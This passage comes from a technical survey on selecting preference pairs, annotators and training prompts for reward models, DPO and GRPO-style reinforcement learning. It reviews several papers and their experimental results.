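The information matrix H then goes out of date. In the worked example, suppose all the past information came from labels, and training rotates the feature differences of those earlier comparisons by 30 degrees but leaves the two candidates' differences unchanged. With H recalculated, the even pair would gain 0.23 instead of 0.01, and the lopsided pair would gain 0.24. A developer who kept the old H would still rank the lopsided pair far ahead, although the two are now almost equally informative. Recalculating H requires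 running every earlier comparison through the updated network.

Fixed features can also fail to capture a difference between responses. If the frozen network represents a correct proof and a subtly flawed one almost identically, z is close to zero, and so is every score based on v. Such pairs therefore get low scores even though labeling them could teach a trainable network to tell the proofs apart. More labels wouldn't help a linear model, because no set of weights can separate responses with the same features.

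Even with a frozen network, there may be more feature directions than labels. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for several models with about 7 billion parameters. With 2,000 labels, H stays at its starting value λ in at least 2,096 directions. As a result, many early choices depend heavily on λ and on how the network scales its features.

Ensembles of fully trained reward models avoid the fixed matrix because each member learns its own features. However, this requires training several large networks, and the members may still make the same mistakes if they all start from the same pretrained model.

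Freezing the network makes experiments easier to interpret, because changing features could obscure the effect of the selection rule. Zhao and Jun give this as a reason for their design. But a reduction in labeling measured with a linear reward model may not carry over to a fully trained one, so a developer would have to test that separately.

### Choosing annotators

The value of a comparison also depends on who makes it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If an annotator answers at random with probability e, the information in a label falls from q(1 − q) to

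$$\frac{(1-e)^2\,[q(1-q)]^2}{\tilde q\,(1-\tilde q)}, \qquad \tilde q = (1-e)\,q + \frac{e}{2}$$

If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, a label keeps 81% of its information for a 50/50 pair, 61% for a 90/10 pair, and only 25% for a 98/2 pair. Lopsided pairs lose more because their informative answers are the surprising ones, which careless annotators also give by accident.

A developer can use this to compare annotators. On an even pair, a label from someone who answers at random 10% of the time is worth about 3.2 labels from someone who answers at random half the time. On a 90/10 pair, it is worth about 5.7. If carelessness doesn't depend on the pair, it is worth paying the more careful annotator up to that many times as much per label. An expert's advantage usually does depend on the pair, since a mathematician has a larger advantage on a subtle proof than on a spelling mistake.

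Zhao and Jun cite dual active learning, a 2024 method by Liu, Shi and Sun that extends D-optimal design to labellers with different levels of expertise. Labellers' effort also matters. Kaufmann and colleagues list a query's simplicity and cost among the factors a selection criterion may need to include, and *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the burden on trainers by querying them only about the most uncertain actions after each episode. The timing of labels can also matter. Christiano and colleagues suspected that contractors who labelled at uneven rates had concentrated their labels on a narrow range of the agent's behaviour.

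## Choosing pairs for direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. A developer can therefore ask how far and in which direction each pair would move the policy.

### The weight on each pair

In DPO, the *implicit reward* of a response y is β log ρ(y), where ρ(y) is again the ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. Let m be the preference margin computed from these rewards. Since the loss is −log σ(m), a training step has the same form as for a reward model, a prediction error times a difference between the two responses:

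$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The weight σ(−m) is the probability of the opposite label under the implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight from the method could cause the language model to degenerate.

The weight depends on the label, so before labelling, a developer has to average over both possible labels. Suppose the implicit rewards favour one response by a margin of d, and let q = σ(d). If the label agrees with the policy, the weight is 1 − q. If it disagrees, the weight is q. With e the probability of disagreement, the mean squared weight is

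$$(1-e)(1-q)^2 + e\,q^2$$

If the policy is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often people agree with it, then e = 1 − q and the expression reduces to q(1 − q). This is largest for near-ties, where it approaches 0.25. Pairs with a larger margin reach 0.25 only if e = 3/4 − q/2.

| Margin | Weight if the label agrees | Weight if it disagrees | Mean squared weight if calibrated | Error rate if calibrated | Error rate needed to match a near-tie |
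|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 5% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 25% |

A calibrated policy is wrong about 5% of the time at a margin of 3. The policy would have to be wrong 27% of the time, nearly six times as often, for these pairs to have the same mean squared weight as near-ties. The required error rate never falls below 25%, however large the margin.

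Once pairs are labelled, the largest weights go to those where the policy disagrees with the label, including those labelled by mistake. Suppose the policy ranks every pair in a set correctly, with a margin of 3 on each, but 10% of the labels are wrong. The correct labels contribute 0.9 × 0.047 ≈ 0.043 to the average weight, and the wrong ones contribute 0.1 × 0.953 ≈ 0.095, or 69% of the total. A developer who kept only the pairs with the largest weights would therefore keep all of the mistakes. Training on the full set shrinks the margins to about 2.2, where the predicted preference is 90%.

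### Labelling the pairs with the largest margins

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) choose pairs with large margins over near-ties in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. In each round, their method draws a few thousand prompts and has the current policy write two responses to each. It sends the 128 pairs with the largest implicit reward margins to GPT-4 for labels, then retrains the original model on all the labels so far. A second version starts with four or eight times as many prompts, keeps those where the policy's responses have the highest entropy, and then ranks the pairs by margin.

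Muldrew and colleagues base their argument on the DPO gradient. A pair gets a weight close to 1 if the policy confidently prefers the worse response, and close to 0 if it confidently prefers the better one, but which case applies is unknown until the pair is labelled. The rule therefore depends on the policy being wrong on at least a quarter of its confident pairs. Muldrew and colleagues expect frequent mistakes early in training, and they did find many confident mistakes among the chosen pairs. But selecting confident predictions will yield more confident mistakes than random choice even if the policy is calibrated, so the relevant measure is the share of confident predictions that are wrong.

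Large margins may also help through the other factor in the gradient. To first order, the margin between two responses is

$$\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\approx \beta\,(\theta-\theta_{ref})\cdot(s_1-s_2)$$

where s₁ and s₂ are their log-likelihood gradients. A large margin thus requires a long gradient difference or one that points along the change made by training so far. This excludes near-ties between almost identical responses. On the other hand, it favours directions in which training has already moved the policy, whereas optimal design favours directions that earlier labels have not covered.

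The experiments used a 774-million-parameter model to complete film reviews and an 805-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with nine runs of each method. On the reviews, choosing by margin raised the win rate over the original model from 76% to 82% with 256 labels, and from 88% to 90% with 768. Adding the entropy step raised the 768-label result to 92%. On the summaries, choosing by margin raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 56% to 60% with 512 labels. Choosing by entropy alone usually gave results close to those of random choice.

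With the first 128 labels, the methods performed about equally well. The policy is still identical to the reference at that point, so every implicit margin is zero and ranking by margin is arbitrary.

Labeller quality also mattered. When Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to judge the same 50 pairs twice, its two judgements matched only about 60% of the time, compared with over 90% for GPT-4. If mistakes are independent and equally common on all pairs, 60% agreement implies an error rate of about 28%. With such labels, pairs at a margin of 3 would have about the same mean squared weight as near-ties even if the policy ranked every one of them correctly, and all the large weights among those pairs would come from wrong labels.

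### Measuring uncertainty with the policy's gradients

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, apply the largest-variance rule from optimal design to the policy itself. Let z be the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards. The method labels the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V=\sum_s z_s z_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over the pairs already chosen (the theory adds a small starting matrix, so that V has an inverse). The sigmoid weight does not appear, so the size of the margin makes no direct difference. ActiveDPO updates V after each choice, which discourages near-duplicates within a batch. It also recomputes the gradients of earlier pairs whenever the policy changes, so V does not go out of date as it would with stored features.

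A full gradient has as many entries as the policy has parameters, so Lin and colleagues use only the gradients of LoRA adapters (small trainable matrices added to the network) and randomly project them onto 8,192 dimensions. They also scale the gradients to unit length, keeping only their directions, to stop response length from influencing the choice of pairs. However, the paper contradicts itself about whether longer responses have larger or smaller gradients. Scaling improved results on long-form question answering and made little difference on Reddit summaries.

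The theory bounds the error in the estimated difference between two rewards by a multiple of this score. It assumes a very wide, fully connected network, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a formal proof for transformers.

In each round of the experiments, a reward model labelled 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. The same reward model scored the final responses. Across two tasks and three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, ActiveDPO generally reached the highest average reward, though not always by a clear margin in the last round. The comparison with APO, the method of Das and colleagues, does not isolate the effect of selection, because ActiveDPO also generated new responses in every round and APO did not.

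Muldrew's rule did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that as the implicit rewards become more accurate, the policy already ranks more of the large-margin pairs correctly. We would expect this from the weights once the error rate on confident pairs drops well below a quarter.

Another experiment supports using the policy's own gradients to choose preference pairs. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different demonstrations, then trained each copy on the same three sets of pairs. One set gave the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other, but a criterion that ignores the policy would have chosen the same pairs for both.

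Computing these gradients requires a forward and a backward pass for every candidate, which is worthwhile only if labels are expensive. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also assumes that labels are expensive, while extra responses are easy to generate. It treats the selection of pairs for DPO as a design problem and optimises the probability of drawing each possible pair.

### Pairing responses that already have scores

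Sometimes a reward model or an automatic metric has scored every response before training, and the developer only has to decide which responses to pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and compared several ways of pairing them by reward. Pairs with small differences in reward performed poorly. Pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean usually worked best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it gave a win rate of 48%, about three percentage points higher than the conventional pairing. None of the pairings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

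This is consistent with the case for near-ties, because the two margins measure different things. A large external reward margin makes it more likely that the preferred response really is better, while a small implicit margin means that the policy has not yet learned to prefer it. As with a reward model, the average update is proportional to the gap between the true preference probability, here implied by the external reward, and the predicted one. With an external margin of 3, this gap is 0.91 when the implicit margin is −3, 0.45 when it is 0, and zero when it is also 3.

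*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) recommends pairs in which the policy gives a much higher probability to the response with the much higher reward. It proves that sampling such pairs more often lowers an upper bound on how slowly DPO converges, but lowering that bound does not prove that training is faster. The policy's probabilities also differ from its implicit rewards. At the start of training, every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5, however unequal the probabilities are.

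Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, ask whether a pair would move the policy in a useful direction. Their goal is text that resembles a particular user's writing, and each response has a utility u, such as its word overlap with what the user actually wrote. They estimate the gradient of expected utility from the two responses in a pair and take its dot product with the DPO step. If the policy has barely moved since it generated the responses, and both log-likelihood gradients have squared length N and an angle between them with cosine c, the result is

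$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,N\,(1-c)\,(u_w-u_l)$$

The factor N(1 − c) is half the squared length of the gradient difference, so a pair scores highly if the policy ranks it wrongly, its responses' gradients point in different directions, and one response is much more useful than the other. Computing all the gradients would take too much computation, so Jin and colleagues assume that they are at right angles and equally long. N(1 − c) is then the same for every pair, and the practical score is σ(−m)(u_w − u_l). This score keeps only one piece of information about direction, which is which response has the higher utility.

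Under this rule, a pair with a utility difference of 0.4 that the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of 3 scores 0.019. A pair with a utility difference of 0.1 that the policy ranks wrongly by a margin of 1 scores 0.073, so the rule selects the second pair.

Jin and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on four writing tasks, with ten candidate responses per prompt. On news headlines, it scored 0.264 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.227 for the best rival method. Choosing the largest utility difference without the sigmoid weight scored 0.251. On the other three tasks, the weight added less than 0.003, so nearly all of the improvement there came from the utility difference.

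That improvement is also hard to attribute to selection, because the utility was itself a ROUGE score and the other methods built their pairs without it. A fairer baseline would draw two of the ten responses at random and label the one with the higher utility as preferred, but the main comparison includes no such baseline.

### A large test against random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests Muldrew's combined rule, which filters prompts by entropy and then picks the pairs with the largest margins. The paper calls this rule uncertainty-based, although its second step chooses the pairs on which the policy is most certain.

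Oh and colleagues ran online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses as it trains, on harmlessness and helpfulness (using Anthropic's dialogue data) and general instruction following (using UltraFeedback). Each setting used 10,000 examples and 625 training steps, with the same labelling budget for both methods and three runs of each. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges included a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one specialised in safety (Beaver-7B) and three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers measured the win rate against the model before DPO and the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

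Across the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Five of them show the range of outcomes (accuracy changes are in percentage points, with standard deviations over three runs):

| Task, judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
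| Harmlessness, Beaver-7B, Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, but in some settings it clearly hurt performance. With the three GPT-5 judges, Qwen2.5-7B won 53% to 58% of comparisons after training on random pairs but only 49% to 52% after training on selected ones, about what the untrained model would score against itself. One possible explanation is that the policy already correctly ranked most of the pairs it was confident about, so those pairs had small weights and training hardly changed the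 policy.

Selection looked most useful in the first two rows, where random choice severely reduced accuracy. In one such case, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. The Beaver judge still preferred this policy to the original model more than 70% of the time, so a high win rate does not rule out this kind of failure.

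The evidence that selection prevents collapse is weak. The standard deviations in the Gemma-2B rows are about as large as one collapsed run out of three would produce. On instruction following with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than nine points on average with both random and selected pairs, and in the last row of the table only the selected pairs led to a collapse. Average losses of this size occurred in six settings with random choice and three with selection. If each reflects a single failed run, that is six out of 81 runs compared with three out of 81, a difference that chance could easily explain.

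Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy also took 20.2 times as long with selection as with random choice (181 seconds compared with 9). Three minutes of computing may still be cheap compared with paying experts for labels, but the selected labels then have to be more useful than random ones.

The study tested only one selection method and no policy larger than 7 billion parameters, so its negative result is weak evidence about criteria that favour near-ties, account for earlier labels or avoid redundancy. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo (2024) found that a simple uncertainty criterion for reward models picked redundant examples, while a method that also selected for varied prompts needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets.

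### Gains from selection and gains from extra data

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for active selection, on mathematics and physics problems. For each problem, the method samples eight solutions, then treats one with the most common final answer as preferred and one with the least common answer as rejected. In each of four rounds, GPT-5, which can see the correct answers, checks 300 of these pairs. Half are the pairs whose preferred answer appeared least often among the eight solutions. The other half have a preferred answer that appeared often, but their problems are unlike those on which earlier checks confirmed the policy's choice. The method also trains on most of the remaining pairs with a common preferred answer, without checking them, and on pairs for new problems that the policy writes itself.

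After four rounds, Llama3-8B solved 43.6% of problems on GSM8K, compared with 34.6% when the 300 checked pairs were chosen at random. However, CoAct trained on about 860 to 1,420 pairs per round for this model, while the baselines had only the checked ones. An ablation without the unchecked pairs and new problems isolates the effect of selection:

| Llama3-8B, accuracy after four rounds | Random choice | CoAct's selection only | Full CoAct |
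|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.6% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH | 12.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WebInstruct (physics) | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

Selection accounted for 1.8 of the 9 points gained on GSM8K and made no difference on MATH. It added 3.9 points on WebInstruct, but that test has only 156 problems, so the gain is about six more correct answers.

Xu and colleagues also compared CoAct with a baseline that they attribute to Muldrew and colleagues. The original method labels the pairs with the largest implicit margins, but Xu and colleagues' version labels those with the smallest, so it tests the choice of near-ties. This choice beat random selection by 0.5 to 7 points in four of six combinations of policy and dataset, and did slightly worse on MATH with both policies.

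The CoAct results also indicate that confident mistakes can be found before labelling. In the last round with Llama3-8B, GPT-5 rejected 83% to 87% of the common-answer pairs that CoAct had selected because they differed from pairs confirmed earlier. CoAct measures confidence by agreement among answers, so the 25% threshold for implicit margins does not apply exactly, but a criterion that finds mistakes this often would easily justify labelling confident pairs.

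The benefit of choosing pairs well also depends on how much the policy has left to learn. On GSM8K, the final accuracies of the five methods differed by up to 9 points for Llama3-8B, which started at 24%, but by only up to 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B, which started at 88%.

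## Which pass rates to train on

When a program can check the answers, the developer chooses prompts instead of pairs, usually by pass rate. The earlier derivation favours prompts near 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there and groups rarely have zero variance. But it assumes that g₁ − g₀ has about the same length for every prompt, and it ignores how a training step on one prompt affects performance on others. In experiments, targeting 50% has sometimes worked well and sometimes done worse than targeting harder prompts.

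### Filtering for medium difficulty

Bae and colleagues filtered prompts by pass rate during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,100 worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO on maths problems. The policy generated a group of 16 rollouts for each problem, and the group entered the batch only if its observed pass rate fell within a chosen band. Sampling continued until the batch held 16 groups, so every update used the same number of rollouts. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, which was 20.2% before GRPO.

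| Observed pass rates kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Between 0 and 1, excluding both | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Six filters with a limit on one side only | 23.8% to 25.9% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the 0.3 to 0.7 band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

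Bae and colleagues report one score per setting, and some of the differences are probably due to chance. One of the five benchmarks is AIME, a competition exam on which each question is worth 3.3 points, so a single question shifts the average by 0.7. Some of the one-sided results are also hard to explain except by chance. Dropping only the groups in which every rollout failed lowered the average to 24.9%, and dropping only those in which every rollout succeeded lowered it to 24.2%, yet dropping both kinds raised it to 27.3%, even though neither kind affects the update through the correctness reward. The average rises steadily as the two-sided band narrows, and this trend is better evidence for the filter than any single comparison.

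Comparing runs after the same number of updates also favours the filter, because the update count leaves out the rollouts that the filter discards. The 0.4 to 0.6 band overtook plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half the updates. But with 16 rollouts, it accepts only groups with 7, 8 or 9 successes, so it rejects a prompt with a true pass rate of 50% about 45% of the time, compared with 8% for the 0.3 to 0.7 band. Filtering still overtook plain GRPO in less wall-clock time, although the strictest band needed so many extra rollouts that training took longer overall.

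Filtering once, before training, takes less compute than filtering throughout, but it worked less well. When Bae and colleagues kept only problems on which the initial policy's pass rate was between 0.2 and 0.8, the final average was 26.3%, no better than plain GRPO. The average was 28.4% when they used a larger model's pass rates instead, and 29.8% when they applied the same band throughout training.

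### Training on the hardest prompts

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found that harder prompts worked better than medium ones. They estimated the difficulty of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K by having each model attempt every problem five times before GRPO. They then trained on subsets containing one tenth of the problems, using the same number of rollouts and updates for each. The table gives the gains in test accuracy, in percentage points.

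| Model | Easiest 10% | Medium 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results every time, but it beat random selection by only 1 to 5 points. Avoiding the easiest problems mattered far more. The hardest subset also did best for all three models tested on a second task, tracking objects as people swap them. That task had only 125 training problems, so each subset contained about 12.

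In another test, Pikus and colleagues split the GSM8K problems at a pass rate of 25%. Qwen3-4B reached 84% accuracy after training on the problems below that rate, 68% after training on an equal number above it, and 77% after training on all of them.

To explain the results, they measured the "learnable percentage", the share of training steps in which a group was mixed, with at least one success and one failure. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, it was 34% for the hardest problems, 25% for medium ones, 19% for random ones and 4% for the easiest. Hard problems can stay useful for longer. Suppose, for example, that training raises the log-odds of success by 3 on every problem. If a problem starts with a 60% pass rate, 98% of its groups of eight are mixed at first, but only 23% are mixed once its pass rate has risen to 97%. If a problem starts at 10%, its pass rate rises to 69% and its share of mixed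 groups rises from 57% to 95%.

Across models and subsets, the learnable percentage accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in gains (R² = 0.66). It doesn't explain why, for both Qwen3 models and Phi-4, the random subset produced a larger gain than the medium subset despite having a lower learnable percentage. This is possibly because a random subset contains a wider range of problems, including some hard ones.

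The difficulty estimates were coarse because they used only five attempts per problem on GSM8K and ten on the object task. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail all five attempts 17% of the time, so the "hardest" subset probably includes many problems of moderate difficulty. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tested how reproducible such labels are, counting a problem as hard if a small model solved it at most 10% of the time. When two hard sets were estimated independently with 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems in either set were in both. The paper projects that reaching 90% would take 242 rollouts per problem. Random labelling errors make the subsets more alike, so they more likely shrank the differences that Pikus and colleagues found than created them.

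Their evidence that training on hard problems improves performance on other tests is much weaker. Of 15 AIME 2025 questions, Qwen3-4B solved five within eight attempts before training, six after training on the hardest problems, and four after training on medium ones.

Pikus and colleagues rank problems by checking five answers to each, which requires an answer key for the whole pool. The ranking therefore cannot save the cost of writing the keys, although they present the method as a way to spend a limited annotation budget.

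### Pass rate at the start and pass rate now

Bae and colleagues selected problems by the current pass rate, while Pikus and colleagues selected them by the pass rate before training. The two methods can favour the same problems, because a filter that always aims for a 50% pass rate moves on to problems that were hard at the start. When Bae and colleagues tested the initial model on the batches from their 0.2 to 0.8 filter, it did worse on the later batches.

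Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run, sampling 32 answers to each at every checkpoint. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the 270 problems that started between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 56 (20.7%) were in that band at the end, and 104 problems from outside the band had entered it. Some of this turnover is sampling noise, since a problem near the edge of the band can move in or out of it without any change in the policy. The difficulty ranking was more stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the initial and final pass rates. A ranking made before training may therefore remain useful after the pass rates are out of date.

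They then compared several difficulty schedules, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with three random seeds. One schedule stayed with medium problems. Another started with easier problems and moved to a harder band whenever progress stalled. Both re-estimated pass rates from eight rollouts during training.

| Training method | GSM8K test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.4% |
| Medium throughout (3 to 5 correct out of 8) | 64.5% |
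| Easy to hard, in an order fixed before training | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to moderately hard (2 to 4 correct) | 65.9% |
| The same staged runs after 100 more updates on harder problems (1 to 3 correct) | 64.1% |

The staged runs beat the medium-only runs with all three seeds, by an average of 1.4 points, or about 19 of the 1,319 test questions. If anything, the comparison slightly favors the three alternatives, because Li and colleagues report the best test score each reached at any point in the run but chose the staged checkpoint using separate problems. However, the staged runs also trained on easier problems first, so the gain may come partly from the sequence. The drop in the last row also appeared with every seed, but longer training may have contributed to it.

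The medium-only schedule barely beat plain GRPO in the runs by Li and colleagues, but a similar filter helped in the experiments by Bae and colleagues. The distinction between initial and current pass rates does not explain this. One difference is that Bae and colleagues replaced the groups they rejected, while in Li and colleagues' runs a problem outside the band contributed no update.

Some problems are too hard for the policy to learn much from. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on easy, medium and hard subsets. The hard subset contained problems that the initial model had failed in all eight attempts. Medium problems helped most and hard ones least, and easy and medium problems together did better than the full dataset. But harder problems were useful as long as the model sometimes solved them. Widening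 the medium subset from problems solved at least once in two attempts to those solved at least once in eight almost always improved the results.

This is compatible with Pikus and colleagues' results, because their hardest tenth of GSM8K still produced mixed groups in 30% to 55% of training steps, depending on the model. Rewarding occasional successes on hard problems can also make a model worse. When *Mechanistically Interpreting* trained on one problem at a time, some hard ones reduced accuracy below that of the initial model. In one example, the model received a reward for guessing "40" on a geometry problem without any reasoning.

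*Beyond Variance* (2026) found that training on one easy and one hard prompt was more reliable than using two high-variance prompts. This is only indirect evidence against targeting a 50% pass rate, because variance here means how much a prompt's accuracy varied during earlier training, which can be high for a prompt that went from 0% to 100%.

### The best pass rate depends on the objective

Davis and Recht show that many algorithms for 0/1 rewards maximise an increasing function φ of the pass rate p, averaged over prompts. By the chain rule, the gradient of φ(p) is φ′(p)∇p. So if an algorithm's average update for a prompt is c(p)∇p, the algorithm maximises the function whose derivative is c.

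For REINFORCE and GRPO, this gives the functions mentioned earlier, p and 2 arcsin √p. Rejection sampling trains only on the correct responses and averages their log-likelihood gradients. That average is g₁, which equals ∇p/p because ∇p = p g₁, so the function is log p. The GRPO and rejection sampling results are approximations for large groups. With eight rollouts, for example, rejection sampling skips most groups from a prompt with a 2% pass rate because they contain no correct response. Its average weight on ∇p is about 7.5, instead of 1/p = 50.

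Multiplying each weight by p(1 − p) shows how strongly a prompt contributes for a given g₁ − g₀:

| Objective, averaged over prompts | Weight on ∇p | Multiplier on g₁ − g₀ | Pass rate with the largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE) | 1 | p(1 − p) | 50% |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | √(p(1 − p)) | 50% |
| 1 − (1 − p)^k (at least one success in k attempts) | k(1 − p)^(k−1) | kp(1 − p)^k | 1/(k + 1) |
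| log p (rejection sampling) | 1/p | 1 − p | Close to 0% |

The third objective, pass@k, is suitable when a model can make several attempts and a checker can pick out a correct one. For k = 8, the multiplier is largest at a pass rate of 11%.

Choosing prompts by pass rate changes the objective again. If w(p) is the relative frequency with which training draws a prompt, the average update is proportional to

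$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[w(p)\,\varphi'(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\Psi(p)\big], \qquad \Psi' = w\,\varphi'$$

where the average is over prompts x. Suppose a developer uses REINFORCE and samples prompts in proportion to p(1 − p). Training then maximises p²/2 − p³/3. Under this objective, raising a prompt from 45% to 55% counts 5.3 times as much as raising one from 0% to 10%, though both improve average accuracy equally. A filter that accepts only prompts between 30% and 70% goes further, giving no credit for raising a prompt from 10% to 20%. Such a prompt can improve only through training on others.

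Dividing each sampled prompt's update by w(p) would restore the original objective, with the same limits as the 1/U correction in active learning.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They point out that a flexible enough policy, trained to the optimum, would solve every prompt every time, whichever function it maximized. In practice, training stops earlier, so the choice of function affects which prompts improve first. Average accuracy is the natural goal if users will see only one answer, but if a model can try a hundred times, raising one problem's pass rate from 0% to 5% is worth much more than raising another's from 60% to 90%.

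*Don't Let Gains FADE* shows this trade-off in experiments. On competitive programming problems, algorithms whose multiplier was largest at pass rates between 25% and 40% gave the best chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. When most training prompts have pass rates below 50%, an algorithm whose multiplier is largest at 50% improves the easier prompts fastest and the hardest ones least.

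The paper's own method, FADE, moves the focus during training to follow the recent average pass rate, p̂. Its multiplier is p(1 − p)^α with α = (1 − p̂)/p̂, which peaks at p = p̂. If the average rises from 25% to 60%, the focus moves from prompts at 25% to prompts at 60%. The schedule of Li and colleagues moved in the opposite direction, towards lower current pass rates. FADE's rationale is that problems still unsolved late in training are often beyond the model's ability or have faulty checks. It achieved higher success rates than the best fixed weightings at every number of attempts tested, but it also adjusts how strongly failures count, so the improvement can't be attributed to the moving focus alone.

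### Giving hard prompts more weight in the loss

Developers can favour hard prompts without changing how often they sample them. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, divide each advantage by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the divisor problem, three of the eight rollouts succeed, so each correct rollout has a weight of 1.67 and each wrong one has a weight of −1. If only one succeeded, the weights would be 7 and −1, compared with 2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. If no rollout succeeds, the method skips the group.

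The name comes from the log-likelihood of a correct answer, log p, which the method approaches as groups grow. The connection runs through pass@k:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{pass@}k$$

With G rollouts, the practical version follows the first G − 1 terms of this sum. More rollouts therefore change the objective by giving more weight to prompts the policy rarely solves, whereas in REINFORCE they only make the gradient estimate less noisy.

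For a finite group of G rollouts at pass rate p, the average multiplier on g₁ − g₀ is 1 − p − (1 − p)^G. It is largest at a pass rate of about 26% with eight rollouts and 6% with 64. Even with this weighting, extremely hard prompts contribute little unless the groups are large enough to contain a success.

Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The method matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks, and GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts to reach the same chance of at least one correct answer. Both methods sampled prompts in the same way, so these gains came from reweighting alone.

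The new method's advantage can take time to appear. When a 360-million-parameter model trained on GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO reached their peak single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and the new method overtook them only after about 30. A developer with a small compute budget might therefore prefer GRPO on a dataset like this. The new method also requires 0/1 rewards.

### Graded rewards

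Reward models and judges that give marks out of 100 have no pass rate, but the spread of their scores limits the gradient in a similar way. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a small spread can slow down an entire training run. Leaving out constants, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

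An eightfold reduction in variance thus doubles this minimum time.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives three responses scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them just as accurately as one that gives 0, 0.5 and 1. But if training doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, the first model's scores produce updates 50 times smaller.

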